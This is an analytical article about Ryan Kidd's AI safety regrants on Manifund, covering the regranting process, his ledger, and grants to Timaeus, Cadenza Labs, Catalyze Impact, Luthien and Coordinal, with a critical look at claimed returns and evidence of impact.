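# Ryan Kidd's AI safety regrants on Manifund

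## How Manifund regranting works and what Kidd has funded

Ryan Kidd, an Australian with a doctorate in physics, co-founded and leads MATS, a research training and mentoring programme for AI safety. The field tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. MATS places its participants, called scholars, with established researchers for ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. Since 2023 Kidd has also been a regrantor on Manifund, a US charity and website where projects ask for funding in public. Manifund gives each regrantor a budget of donors' money, and the regrantor chooses alone which projects to recommend for grants, called regrants. By early November 2026 Kidd had made 78 regrants, totalling just under half a million dollars.

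The idea of regranting came from the Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's philanthropic fund, which gave out about $100 million in six months. Manifund launched its own version in 2023 with roughly $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor. Fourteen regrantors received between $50,000 and $400,000 each. The donor nominated those who received $400,000, and Manifund's staff picked those who received $50,000, the size of Kidd's first budget. By July 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*.

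### From proposal to close-out report

A regrant usually starts with a public proposal, which anyone can post on Manifund. The applicant describes the project and sets a funding target, a deadline, and a minimum amount, below which the project gets no money. A regrantor who already knows of a promising project can also write the proposal for the recipient, under the rules in *Process for selecting grantees* by Manifold for Charity (Manifund's legal name).

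The regrantor then offers a sum and explains why in a comment. The offer stays pending until the total offered reaches the minimum. Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount and the explanation, and it advises people with sensitive projects to go to other funders.

Legally, the regrantor only recommends a grant. A sample Manifund *Grant Agreement* from August 2026 states that the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant". The recipient signs first, promising to spend the money on the project, stay out of election campaigns and return any left over. In almost all cases, the recipient also agrees not to lobby for legislation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. They may veto any grant, though they say they defer strongly to the regrantor, and they review grants more closely when regrantors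 fund their own projects.

After approval, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund wrote in 2025 that the money can reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. The agreement lets Manifund request a progress report every six months and a close-out report on results and spending when the project ends. The close-out report is often the best public evidence of what a regrant paid for, but grantees write it themselves, so it is not an independent evaluation.

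### The case for regranting, and the doubts

Speed is the advantage Manifund stresses most. One person decides, so no committee has to meet, and a regrantor can promise money to someone who has not yet thought of applying. Manifund also expects regrantors to take more speculative bets than a committee would, because they decide alone and answer for the results under their own names.

The other large claim for regranting is that it makes use of private knowledge. A researcher who has mentored a younger colleague has seen how that colleague works, and a donor without contacts in the field can rely on that judgement by paying into the mentor's budget. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), a review by Jesse Richardson of Manifund's staff, gives the first grants to Timaeus as the model case. The main funder had mentored one of the founders at MATS, and Kidd added a smaller sum.

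Joel Becker, another of the 2023 regrantors, had expected a wide professional network to be his edge. In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, he reported that only one of his eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that part of a $50,000 budget was too little for the opportunities a network can offer, such as a good person about to start a good organisation. Still, three of his grantees asked for funding only because he had prompted them to, a real service that a funder who waits for applications cannot provide.

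Regrantors' public reasons for their grants are meant to help other funders decide what to fund. Richardson gives the example of Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research. Leech received $9,000 from Kidd and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. But Open Philanthropy's grantmaker learned of the proposal from a forum post by Manifund. The example is good evidence that publicity helps, but weaker evidence that anyone acted on the regrantors' reasoning.

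In its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund argued that regrantors are useful even though foundations already employ full-time grantmakers, who might be expected to do better. It said that any grantmaker sees only part of the field, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. It added that finding another good regrantor is easier than hiring, training and managing another layer of foundation staff, and that regrantors learn on the job.

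This seems right for small budgets but is less convincing for large ones. Becker expected the returns on one regrantor's giving to fall faster than a central organisation's, because an individual comes across only so many good projects and funds the best of them early. If he is right, the argument favours giving many regrantors small budgets over increasing one regrantor's budget, and Kidd's budget grew fivefold in its second year. Manifund's evidence for its reply is a short list of successes that it picked in hindsight from more than 300 grants. Such a list can show that regrantors sometimes find important projects early, but not whether they do so more often than professionals.

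Readers of the 2023 launch announcement had other worries. One, who had worked at the Long-Term Future Fund, liked that fund's practice of averaging several people's votes and wanted a full-time investigator to serve all the regrantors. Another pointed out that regrantors who know the same people will find the same projects, and Manifund conceded that its first cohort came overwhelmingly from the US and the San Francisco Bay Area. Kidd has partly addressed this by putting about $25,000 into a training course and a shared office in Australia and into travel to a conference in New Zealand.

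### What the ledger holds

As of 4 November 2026, Kidd's public ledger listed 78 paid grants totaling $491,705. The median grant was $5,000, and the largest was $39,000, for an AI safety textbook. Fifty-one grants were for $5,000 or less, but they made up only 29% of the money. The nine grants above $10,000 made up 38%.

Kidd received budgets of $50,000 in 2023, $250,000 in 2024, $100,000 in 2025 and $145,000 in 2026, the last in four deposits. Another $600 deposit and about $11,000 in donations from other users bring the total to about $557,000. After his grants and a few one-dollar tips, exactly $65,000 remains, which matches the balance on his page. These figures exclude pending offers.

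The same ledger shows $290,323 coming in under the label "MATS Program", including single payments of $150,000 and $80,000. This is MATS's own fundraising, which runs through Kidd's account but is separate from his regranting budget. Six withdrawals removed the same total. The first, for $190,178, fits Kidd's public statement that donations had paid for 8.5 additional scholars at $22,400 each.

His first five grants used up exactly the first $50,000, an average of $10,000 each. His average grant has since fallen, even though his budget has grown. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, Kidd made 38 of the 146 grants, more than any other regrantor. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, was second with 30. Kidd's grants totaled about $213,000, roughly a tenth of the $2.0 million granted in the cycle. His average was $5,600, compared with roughly $16,500 for everyone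 else. One grant from Nanda, to the research group Forethought, was $200,000.

Kidd makes small grants to a wide range of projects. He is not always the first or only funder. At least one other regrantor also gave to 16 of the 36 projects he backed in that cycle, and those projects received a little over half of his money. He also seems to use standard grant sizes, since 17 grants in the whole ledger are for exactly $5,000 and 13 are for exactly $10,000.

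By regranting this way, Kidd avoids most of what Manifund considers problematic. Richardson's review also discussed three regrants that had suited the programme poorly: $200,000 to the forecasting group Epoch AI, $250,000 from a regrantor to a publication of his own organisation, and $100,000 to the policy group SaferAI. Chen noted that each was a large regrant ($100,000 or more) from a single, extremely busy regrantor to an established, well-funded organisation. He cautioned against treating this pattern as a verdict, since most regrants come from a single regrantor and people are often busy because they are good.

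All of Kidd's grants are well below $100,000. He is busy running MATS, and Manifund would like its regrantors to have at least five hours a month for the work. Some of his recipients are also well funded. His $5,000 for Forethought was part of $365,000 from five regrantors, so it probably produced little that would not have happened without it. Keeping grants small limits the damage a poor one can do, but a small grant to a large organisation may change nothing.

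The table sorts the 78 grants by purpose, mostly on the strength of their titles.

| Purpose | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-building | 19 | $168,177 | 34% |
| Research | 18 | $149,497 | 30% |
| Policy | 7 | $62,000 | 13% |
| Public communication and campaigning | 11 | $46,629 | 9% |
| Animals and digital minds | 4 | $20,000 | 4% |
| Travel and application fees | 11 | $13,152 | 3% |
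| Forecasting and pandemics | 5 | $11,250 | 2% |
| Unclear from the title | 3 | $21,000 | 4% |

Field-building here means work that brings people into AI safety or supports them there, such as courses, offices and incubators. Some grants could fit more than one category. For example, the field-building row includes $25,000 to PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS, for a programme that trains researchers and supports their research. If that grant were counted as research, research would be the largest category. The policy row includes $20,000 for a project that is no longer on the site.

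The public information does not show that Kidd, the head of MATS, funds mostly MATS alumni. Four grants, together worth $50,000 or a tenth of his total, went to teams with a founder whom Kidd's comments or the project's page identify as a former MATS participant: Timaeus, Cadenza Labs, the incubator Catalyze Impact and Principled Agents. This is a minimum because the ledger does not mark alumni, and the true share is probably higher. But the ledger also includes the musical, the documentaries, the treaty campaign and the city groups, which would be odd choices for someone who was mainly supporting former scholars.

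The early-career half is more accurate if it refers to who benefits. Direct help for individuals, such as a flight to a conference or a poster fee, accounts for 11 grants and only $13,152. Far more money went to the courses and organisations that newcomers pass through.

### Stated priorities and written reasons

Kidd describes his ethics as largely preference utilitarian, meaning roughly that he judges outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. His profile names three broad priorities. He wants neglected safety research that companies have little commercial reason to do and that adds little to AI's capabilities. He wants democratic ways to monitor and regulate dangerous technology, especially AI and synthetic biology. And he wants society to have several layers of defence against accidents, pandemics, great-power war and totalitarianism.

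Below these, Kidd lists eight things he would like people to propose, and his grants match the list unevenly. He asked for community spaces outside the Bay Area and London, and funded an office in Sydney and a group in Los Angeles. He also asked for incubators and new nonprofits, and funded both. Funding for doctoral students comes first on the list, but judging by their titles, none of his grants went to this except $500 towards graduate-school application fees. None appears to have funded the advisory service he wanted for prospective doctoral students, either. Someone has to come forward with a project before a regrantor can fund it, and a doctorate costs many times his usual grant.

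When Kidd explains a grant at length, he covers the points in favour, his reservations, how he set the amount, and conflicts of interest, in that order. The conflicts range from unpaid advisory roles to ties with former scholars. For example, in favour of a 2024 conference about AI, animals and digital minds, he wrote that few academics study whether digital minds could have moral standing, and that the event was surprisingly cheap. His main reservation was that he thought it a bad idea to align the first transformative AI systems with the interests of nonhumans, because this would make it harder for democratic institutions to correct those systems at a dangerous time. He therefore funded only the digital minds portion, which was about a quarter of the sessions. A quarter of $5,500 is $1,375, which he rounded up to $1,500. He declared no conflict of interest.

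Readers can check reasoning like this and notice when later grants fit poorly with it. In November 2025, Kidd gave $10,000 to CaML, whose proposal is titled "AGI alignment to nonhumans".

His other amounts follow several rules of thumb. He sometimes gives the minimum a project needs to start, sometimes the whole cost if it is low, and sometimes enough to keep an organisation running for a few months. He said he chose $2,000 for Calibration City, a site that measures the accuracy of prediction markets, "somewhat arbitrarily", and that he expected less from it than from the projects he had given $5,000 or more.

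The comments can help a project even without a grant. In 2026 Jonathan Elsworth Eicher, who studies how bad behaviour might spread between AI agents that share code, thanked Kidd for his analysis and answered four reservations. He conceded that one was a risk his team was accepting. Kidd's ledger shows no payment to Eicher's project.

Kidd's reasons do not appear on Manifund for every grant. The dashboard quotes other regrantors' reasons for funding Forethought and the training organisation Apart Research, but shows only an amount beside Kidd's name. His most recent grant was $10,000 to Principled Agents, a nonprofit that tries to define goals that are safe for a powerful AI to pursue. Its page has endorsements from several researchers but no reasons signed by Kidd.

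## The 2023 grant to the founders of Timaeus

Kidd's first regrant was $20,000 to the researchers who were founding Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure forms inside neural networks. The grant was 40% of his first budget. Manifund now uses the project as its main example of what regranting can achieve, because Timaeus has since merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant.

### What the researchers proposed

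A neural network learns its computation from data during training, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that computation from the finished network. In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland asked for money on Manifund to test developmental interpretability, a related approach in which researchers study the network while it trains. The idea was that new structure forms at phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in how the network computes. If so, researchers could find the structure by finding the transitions. Abrupt changes also matter for safety because the results of a test run before one may not hold afterwards.

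The approach builds on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are like this. The theory assigns each solution a learning coefficient, λ, which is low if the parameters can move a long way without changing what the model does. A low λ means a simple solution. Roughly, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

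nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a more accurate one has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 20. The crude solution wins at 1,000 examples. But the first term grows faster than the second, and at around 2,300 examples the accurate solution overtakes it. That switch is a phase transition. The formula is about the amount of data, and the researchers were betting that similar switches dominate the course of training.

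They gave themselves six months to test whether this research programme was workable. They would start with two cases where other researchers already understood some of the structure: a toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions, and induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. They would then look for transitions in a wider range of models and compare the structures that formed at each transition with those present at the end of training. They planned to write papers and to assess confidentially whether the work could speed up AI capabilities, a risk they considered quite low for the first year and were less sure about after that.

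The team consisted of Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. They had just run a summit on singular learning theory with about 40 people in person and 140 online. They had no other funding for the project yet, though they had applied to two other funders.

### Why Kidd gave $20,000

Kidd made the grant mostly because of the people involved. Hoogland had been a MATS scholar in the winter of 2022–23, and Kidd thought the research was impressive and liked how Hoogland responded to criticism. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, endorsed the work and had already made a regrant of his own. Kidd had also recently met Murfet, a mathematician, at a conference and was impressed by Murfet's plan for Australia's first academic lab dedicated to AI safety.

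He also liked the field because few people were working on it and he hoped it might eventually help predict dangerous capabilities such as deception. From running MATS, he knew of many former physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way in, and this research suited their skills.

Hoogland and Murfet told Kidd that they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. Larger funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund seemed to Kidd more reluctant, or at least slower.

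Kidd admitted that after reading several posts and watching several talks he still did not "entirely grasp the research direction". He wrote that he could have spent longer on it but was "more than confident enough to recommend $20k". He also noted that Hoogland was young to run a research organisation, that Murfet was new to AI safety, and that the university might not be an ideal home for the team.

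Hoogland had quoted a price of about $40,000 for one paper, roughly a research assistant's pay for a year, so Kidd funded half and invited other regrantors to fund the rest. He mentioned that Hoogland was a former scholar but did not consider this a conflict of interest.

Relying on Hubinger's technical judgement seems reasonable, since Hubinger had supervised Hoogland's research and was putting in more money. But it means Kidd's grant was not an independent second opinion on the mathematics. Kidd added his own knowledge of Hoogland and a willingness to pay quickly.

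### When the money came, and what followed

Kidd made his grant in late September 2023 at the earliest, and probably in October, although Manifund's 2026 fundraising appeal, *Regranting in 2026*, dates all four regrants to August 2023. He met Murfet at EAGxAustralia 2023, which ran from 22 to 24 September. A summer newsletter from Manifund introduced Kidd as a new regrantor and reported the first $112,000, which Hubinger led after Rachel Weinberg, another regrantor, offered to match 10%. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) launched the organisation on 22 October in *Announcing Timaeus*, when they had just finished hiring research assistants.

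The regrants eventually came to $143,200, with Marcus Abramovitch as the fourth regrantor. Kidd gave 14% of the total, after others had given more than three-quarters of it.

The next money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that autumn. Manifund put the sum at $500,000 in one post and $455,000 in another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 through its own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran alongside it. The total is $455,400, all from Jaan Tallinn, so the lower figure is right if it includes both programmes.

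Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later recommended much larger grants to Timaeus, including two in January 2025 totalling $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Manifund also reports a $2 million grant from the same funder that year.

In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit first called Sequent. Resolution aims to find principled reasons to expect an advanced AI system to stay safe in situations that nobody can test beforehand, and to use AI to automate much of the research. Four of its seven named founders came from Timaeus, and three came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, to whom the research directors report. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring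 success and computing needs.

### The 53x return

Manifund (2026) estimated what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credited Timaeus with $32 million, or 20% of Resolution's grant, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,200 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date. Kidd's $20,000 would be worth about $1.07 million.

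Manifund treated all donations in a year as a single funding round and supposed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. Dividing one year's fundraising by another's gives a return only under such assumptions. If the fraction sold were a tenth, raising $600,000 would imply a value of $6 million and raising $32 million would imply $320 million, about 53 times as much.

This leaves out dilution, which reduces earlier investors' share of a start-up when it issues new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, a donor from 2023 would have kept about half of the original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and the return would fall to 27x.

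The 20% figure is a guess. Manifund called it conservative because about half of the founders came from Timaeus, but acknowledged that Irving might deserve much of the credit for the grant. Singular learning theory is also only one part of Resolution's programme, which includes game theory and methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The table shows how much the result depends on choices like these.

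| Assumption | Return | Regrantors' $143,200 | Kidd's $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's: 20% of $160M | 53x | $7.6M | $1.07M |
| 20% of the $108M base only | 36x | $5.2M | $0.72M |
| Manifund's, with a fifth sold each later year | 27x | $3.9M | $0.55M |
| 5% of $160M | 13x | $1.9M | $0.27M |
| 50% of $160M | 133x | $19.1M | $2.67M |

If only the base grant counts, the regrants roughly equal Manifund's whole budget instead of comfortably exceeding it. With dilution they fall short.

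A more basic problem is that none of this is research impact. A start-up investor can sell shares for cash, but Resolution has yet to spend the $160 million. The amount reflects how much Coefficient Giving expects from the new organisation. A large funder's decision to back the people involved after examining them is some evidence that the early donors chose well, but the funder could be wrong.

Manifund picked this case in hindsight, as it did its other examples. It defends this by saying that giving is "hits-based", so a few successes can prove a programme's value. A grant that repaid the whole budget would indeed make the programme worth running even if every other grant achieved nothing, but the return on this grant is hypothetical.

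The number is even less useful for judging Kidd. Manifund pooled the whole year's donations, so the same 53x multiple applies to every dollar from 2023, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. By this method, that slower funder's $455,400 would be worth about $24 million. The calculation therefore cannot show that giving in August was better than giving in November, and speed is the advantage Manifund wants regranting to have. It also doesn't distinguish Hubinger, who led the round, from Kidd, who joined after most of the money was in.

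### How much difference the early money made

The grant is better judged by what would have happened without it. Hoogland said that the regrants were the team's first funding for research and let them "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". Hoogland was also fairly sure that having public backers played a significant part in securing later grants. The dates are consistent with this account, since the first regrants came in the summer and the next large grant in the autumn, though a grateful grantee may overstate how much a grant helped.

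Richardson, who reviewed the grant for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have received the later funding anyway. If so, the regrants gave Timaeus a head start of some months and a more secure beginning, but most of the $32 million can't be credited to them.

Manifund (2025) made the stronger claim that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd "likely helped" Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is plausible because the fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a persuasive comment might have needed to win over only one person. However, the same round included $50,900 for another project on developmental interpretability and $20,000 for the organisers of the summit, so the people making those decisions were evidently already interested in the field.

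The first $112,000 accounts for most of the months of head start. Kidd's $20,000 arrived perhaps a few weeks before the larger grant and probably let the team hire a research assistant sooner, though another regrantor might have stepped in if he hadn't. Austin Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus, in which regrantors agreed that it was good but were unsure whose budget the money should come from. Kidd at least settled that question for his $20,000. A quicker hire is a decent result for a grant equal to half a research assistant's yearly pay.

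### What the research has found

The answer to the six-month question was mostly favourable, though the original hypothesis needed changing. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus' 2024 funding proposal, reported that the team and its collaborators had detected phase transitions in simple models, including the toy network from the first proposal. Larger models developed in stages without the same sharp transitions, and the researchers could identify these stages by estimating the learning coefficient. In some stages the coefficient fell substantially while the model's error barely changed, so the new measure detected changes that the usual one would miss.

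Richardson took this as validation of the key insight about phase transitions, which is a little generous, since the work started from abrupt transitions and the larger models changed more gradually. The measuring tool may be the more lasting result. The team had applied it to models with hundreds of millions of parameters by the 2024 proposal, and later reported extending it to models with billions.

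Several of the people who backed the work did not feel able to judge whether the tool makes AI safer. Richardson, much like Kidd, claimed no inside view of the work's chances. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, helped fund the 2024 proposal but said he did not understand singular learning theory well enough to assess it. He was somewhat sceptical because he had seen other elegant mathematical approximations of neural networks explain rather little. But he was impressed by how well the team worked, and he expected it to change course if the theory proved a dead end.

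The 2024 proposal was for a second project, and Kidd's ledger shows no payment to it. Timaeus asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. Its close-out report, from August 2026, is therefore evidence about where the research went and not about what Kidd's $20,000 bought. The results were mixed:

- The team planned a safety test based on a model's internal workings. It never published the main study, partly because other researchers had taken up some of the key ideas. Some of the rest went into a 2025 paper, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which the UK's AI Security Institute funded.
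- It did not build the proposed detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Someone else independently completed a similar project, successfully, with a closely related method.
- Work on why training might favour deceptive behaviour led to a 2025 position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, and continued in *Patterning* (2026), which targets biases in the models that developers use to score an AI's answers during training.
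- It dropped a study of jailbreaks that use very long prompts, but explored related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026).

The field that Kidd helped to start is still producing research three years later, some of it now on practical safety problems. But the close-out report does not describe any developer changing how it trains or tests a leading model because of this work. Resolution's founders, four of them from Timaeus, wrote in 2026 that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They also expect that singular learning theory will not be enough on its own. It might show when to intervene in training, but researchers would still need other methods to decide what behaviour to aim for.

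## Grants to MATS alumni and to an incubator for new organisations

Kidd spent 80% of his first $50,000 on three teams that each included a former MATS scholar. Besides funding Timaeus, he gave $5,000 to the research group Cadenza Labs and $15,000 to Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people start AI safety organisations. Kay Kozaronek, a co-founder of Cadenza, also belonged to Catalyze's core team, and Stan van Wingerden of Timaeus sat on the board of Catalyze's foundation.

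### Cadenza Labs

All four members of Cadenza had been through MATS. In their Manifund proposal from autumn 2023, they asked for money to study whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, whatever answer it gives. They were improving a method called contrast-consistent search, which looks for this representation without human labels. A researcher gives the model a statement and its negation, records the activity inside the network for each, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the two records. The probe should give the two versions probabilities that add up to one, and training penalises it for assigning 50% to each. Truth fits that pattern, but so can other features of a text, so the group's main question was whether the probe measured what they intended.

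Their previous grant had run out at the end of September, and they did not know when they would hear about a new one. They wanted at least three months' salary for four people, and ideally six months' salary, an office and computing for five. Kidd paid $5,000 around the end of the year, which comes to about $400 a month each for four people over three months.

In the end the Manifund money mostly paid for a trip to a residency at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley that had invited the team. According to Cadenza's close-out report, it covered flights, food and lodging for two people, plus some computing and costs for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. ICML's mechanistic interpretability workshop accepted the group's paper on using clustering to improve such probes. A more selective conference was still reviewing the paper when the group reported back.

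The proposal had aimed for at least one paper at an academic conference. A workshop is a lower bar, but finishing this paper was progress for a group that had admitted to producing mostly drafts so far. Kidd's grant probably helped make the stay in Berkeley possible, which is much less than keeping a research group going.

### Three months' runway for Catalyze

Alexandra Bos started Catalyze and ran it with Kozaronek and Gábor Szórád, who had spent 15 years in operations and business. They thought existing safety organisations were growing too slowly to employ all the capable people who wanted to join. Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* describes their plan for a three-month course for up to 20 people, one month online and two in London. It would pair researchers with entrepreneurs, teach them to run an organisation and introduce them to funders. The full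 version would cost $635,000, and the team would try a reduced one if it raised at least $260,000.

Kidd asked in the comments what $5,000 to $10,000 would fund, and Bos answered that $5,000 would cover about a month of runway. Kidd gave $15,000, reasoning that three months was more than enough time for a larger donor to provide funding. This was also exactly the amount left in his budget after his other four grants, which may have influenced his decision.

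In his comment on the grant, Kidd argued that the field needed more organisations to employ graduates of training programmes, to audit AI systems and to pursue neglected research ideas. Many MATS scholars wanted to start organisations, but most had no business experience and knew few suitable co-founders. He knew Kozaronek fairly well and the other two less well. He saw nobody else preparing to run such an incubator.

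His main reservation was that Bos and Kozaronek had little experience building organisations, and that nobody on the core team had much experience choosing between safety projects. He also worried that the incubator might help projects that speed up AI capabilities, and that there might not yet be enough senior researchers to lead many new groups. He advised Catalyze to find another adviser with grantmaking experience and to run a small trial before a large programme.

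Kidd's grant looks well timed. At $5,000 a month, the $30,000 that Catalyze had received from Lightspeed Grants in August 2023 would have lasted until about February 2024, and Kidd's money would have extended that to about May. Around then, Bos reported that the team had raised roughly $130,000. This was only half the stated minimum, but they went ahead with an adjusted programme, which began in November 2024, several months later than planned.

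Kidd supplied nearly all of the roughly $16,000 that Catalyze raised on Manifund, and the team spent it mainly on salaries while it looked for the rest of its funding. The founders might have kept working unpaid for three months, but a new organisation with no income can easily lose people in that time.

### What the pilot achieved

More than 200 people applied to the pilot, and Catalyze listed eleven organisations that took part. Not all of them started because of the pilot. TamperSec, which makes security hardware for AI chips, had been working full-time since September 2024 with other backers. At least seven of the eleven named only one founder, which is a little disappointing for a programme centred on matching people with co-founders.

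In Catalyze's close-out report, Bos wrote that participants thought the programme had sped up the founding of their organisations by about 11 months on average. After the online phase, 66% said their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% said so after the London phase.

These figures are weak evidence. Each participant had to guess how a year without the programme would have gone, and nobody followed a comparison group of rejected applicants. The participants had just spent months on the programme, and some hoped to raise money through Catalyze's contacts, so they had reasons to answer generously. The report doesn't give the number of respondents. In a group of 20, the planned maximum, each answer would shift the result by five percentage points.

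The average time saved may omit the people who felt they had benefited most. Ronak Mehta, who co-founded Coordinal Research, could not imagine that organisation existing without Catalyze, and such an answer is hard to convert into a number of months. When Catalyze advertised for staff in September 2025, it wrote that the programme had either enabled the founding of an organisation or saved 11 months.

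Catalyze had hoped that at least 30% of its organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. The three that Bos picked out as promising were still well short of that within a few months of finishing, having raised nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000, though the year was not yet up.

Some of that money may also have come from Kidd. The two larger sums went to Luthien and Coordinal, and he funded both in spring 2025. If those totals include his grants, his later giving is part of the evidence that his earlier grant worked.

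In September 2025, Catalyze was planning to run several programmes a year from 2026. A copy of its website saved by Longterm Wiki shows that it still described the incubator in March 2026.

### Luthien and Coordinal

Luthien builds oversight tools for AI systems in use. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, is a MATS alumnus who had worked as an engineer at Meta and Amazon. Kidd gave Luthien $20,000 around the start of April 2025. Luthien already had a $150,000 seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so that fund had taken on most of the early risk.

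Kidd's $20,000 grant to Dhyani's proposal, *Luthien*, was too small to settle whether Dhyani could hire a second person full-time. The proposal first suggested that another $5,000 would make Dhyani reasonably confident of making the hire. In May, after working through budgets for the coming year, Dhyani raised the threshold to $100,000 and put the existing money towards runway instead.

Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and publicly asked Kidd why he had made it. Six months later Kidd had not replied on the project's page, so other donors could not learn from his reasoning.

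Luthien received a total of $170,470 through Manifund, according to the transactions on Dhyani's profile. A later version of the proposal also mentions $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In March 2026 Luthien was still inviting programmers to try its software. By the summer Dhyani had written a post-mortem and moved on to Separatrix, with about $30,000 left over from Luthien.

Separatrix aims to make it more likely that AI systems cooperate with people. Dhyani wrote in its 2026 Manifund proposal, *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, that much of the agenda came from working on Luthien. Part of the work is to look for ways to test a model without deceiving it about whether the situation is real. Separatrix has received about $205,000 through Manifund, none of it from Kidd as of early November. Luthien lasted little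 more than a year after Kidd's grant, but its founder is still working on AI safety, with new backers.

Coordinal changed when Mehta's project, Lyra Research, merged with Vectis AI and Jacques Thibodeau joined as co-founder. Catalyze had listed the two men, both MATS alumni, as founders of separate organisations, so the merger reduced the pilot's eleven organisations to ten. They wanted to automate safety research with software that would take a research plan, read the background literature, write and run the experiments, and draft a report. Computing would cost roughly $100 for a reasonably sized project.

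Software that automates safety research could also automate work on capabilities, a danger close to the one Kidd had raised about Catalyze. To address this risk, Mehta and Thibodeau said in their proposal that they would keep the core system private, give access only to vetted alignment researchers and publish only the findings. Kidd gave them $10,000.

They had asked for money to launch a nonprofit. In the second half of 2025, Mehta announced that Coordinal had become a company because that structure made it easier to grow. Coordinal turned the $125,062 donated through Manifund into an investment, under an agreement that normally gives the investor shares later. If someone buys the company, Manifund will return the proceeds to the donors' Manifund balances in proportion to what they gave. Kidd's share is 8%, which would go back into his regranting budget.

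That treats the donors fairly, and it could fund more grants. But a company has to earn money, which makes a promise to restrict access harder to keep. Mehta said that over the following months Coordinal would adopt a legal structure to protect its mission.

### Individual researchers and stipends

Kidd has also supported individual projects and trips. The larger research grants include $10,000 in 2024 to evaluate unlearning techniques, which aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. In 2026 he gave $5,000 to stress-test methods for finding hidden behaviour in models, using the AuditBench benchmark. Kidd's ledger lists a title and an amount for these grants but no results.

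Most of the travel grants are between $500 and about $2,000. One paid $502 towards a researcher's travel from China to ControlConf, a conference on controlling untrusted AI systems. Another gave a student $900 to present interpretability work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It is hard to find out whether these trips changed anyone's research or career. A $1,300 grant for presenting a poster at an ICML workshop was retroactive, so it can't have caused the trip, although the prospect of being repaid may encourage others to go.

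Kidd is more doubtful about paying young researchers for years at a time. In an online discussion of a MATS report on the skills that safety teams need, he considered no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years for talented people. He wrote that even with far more Manifund money, he was not sure this would be the right use of it, because the recipients might lack mentors, useful feedback on their work, practical support or access to the most advanced models.

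He objects to the missing support, not the length. In the same discussion he asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation, did not offer such stipends together with mentorship. The argument is sensible, since a newcomer working alone can spend a long time on a bad idea before anyone notices. It also favours programmes like the one Kidd runs. The argument is weaker for the rare researcher whose idea no existing mentor would choose. Kidd thinks MATS itself serves such people poorly, because it is too short to develop people who create new lines of research and it selects scholars to suit its mentors' preferences.

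### Conflicts of interest

Kidd described his ties to Catalyze in detail. He advised it unpaid and promised never to accept money for the role. Kozaronek was a former MATS scholar, and Kidd expected many participants to be alumni too. MATS aims to help create new safety organisations, so its funders may judge it by what its alumni achieve. Catalyze also hoped to use the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that Kidd had co-founded. He sat on its board but drew no income from it.

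What he expected came about. The pilot took place at that office, and at least three of its founders were MATS alumni.

Yet when Kidd funded Timaeus only months earlier, he wrote that Jesse Hoogland's time at MATS was not a conflict of interest. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If MATS benefits when its alumni do well, it benefited from Timaeus too, and probably by more. The Catalyze conflict was stronger because Kidd had a formal role there and none at Timaeus, but this is a difference of degree. He did disclose Hoogland's tie to MATS, so by his later reasoning his only mistake was saying that it was not a conflict.

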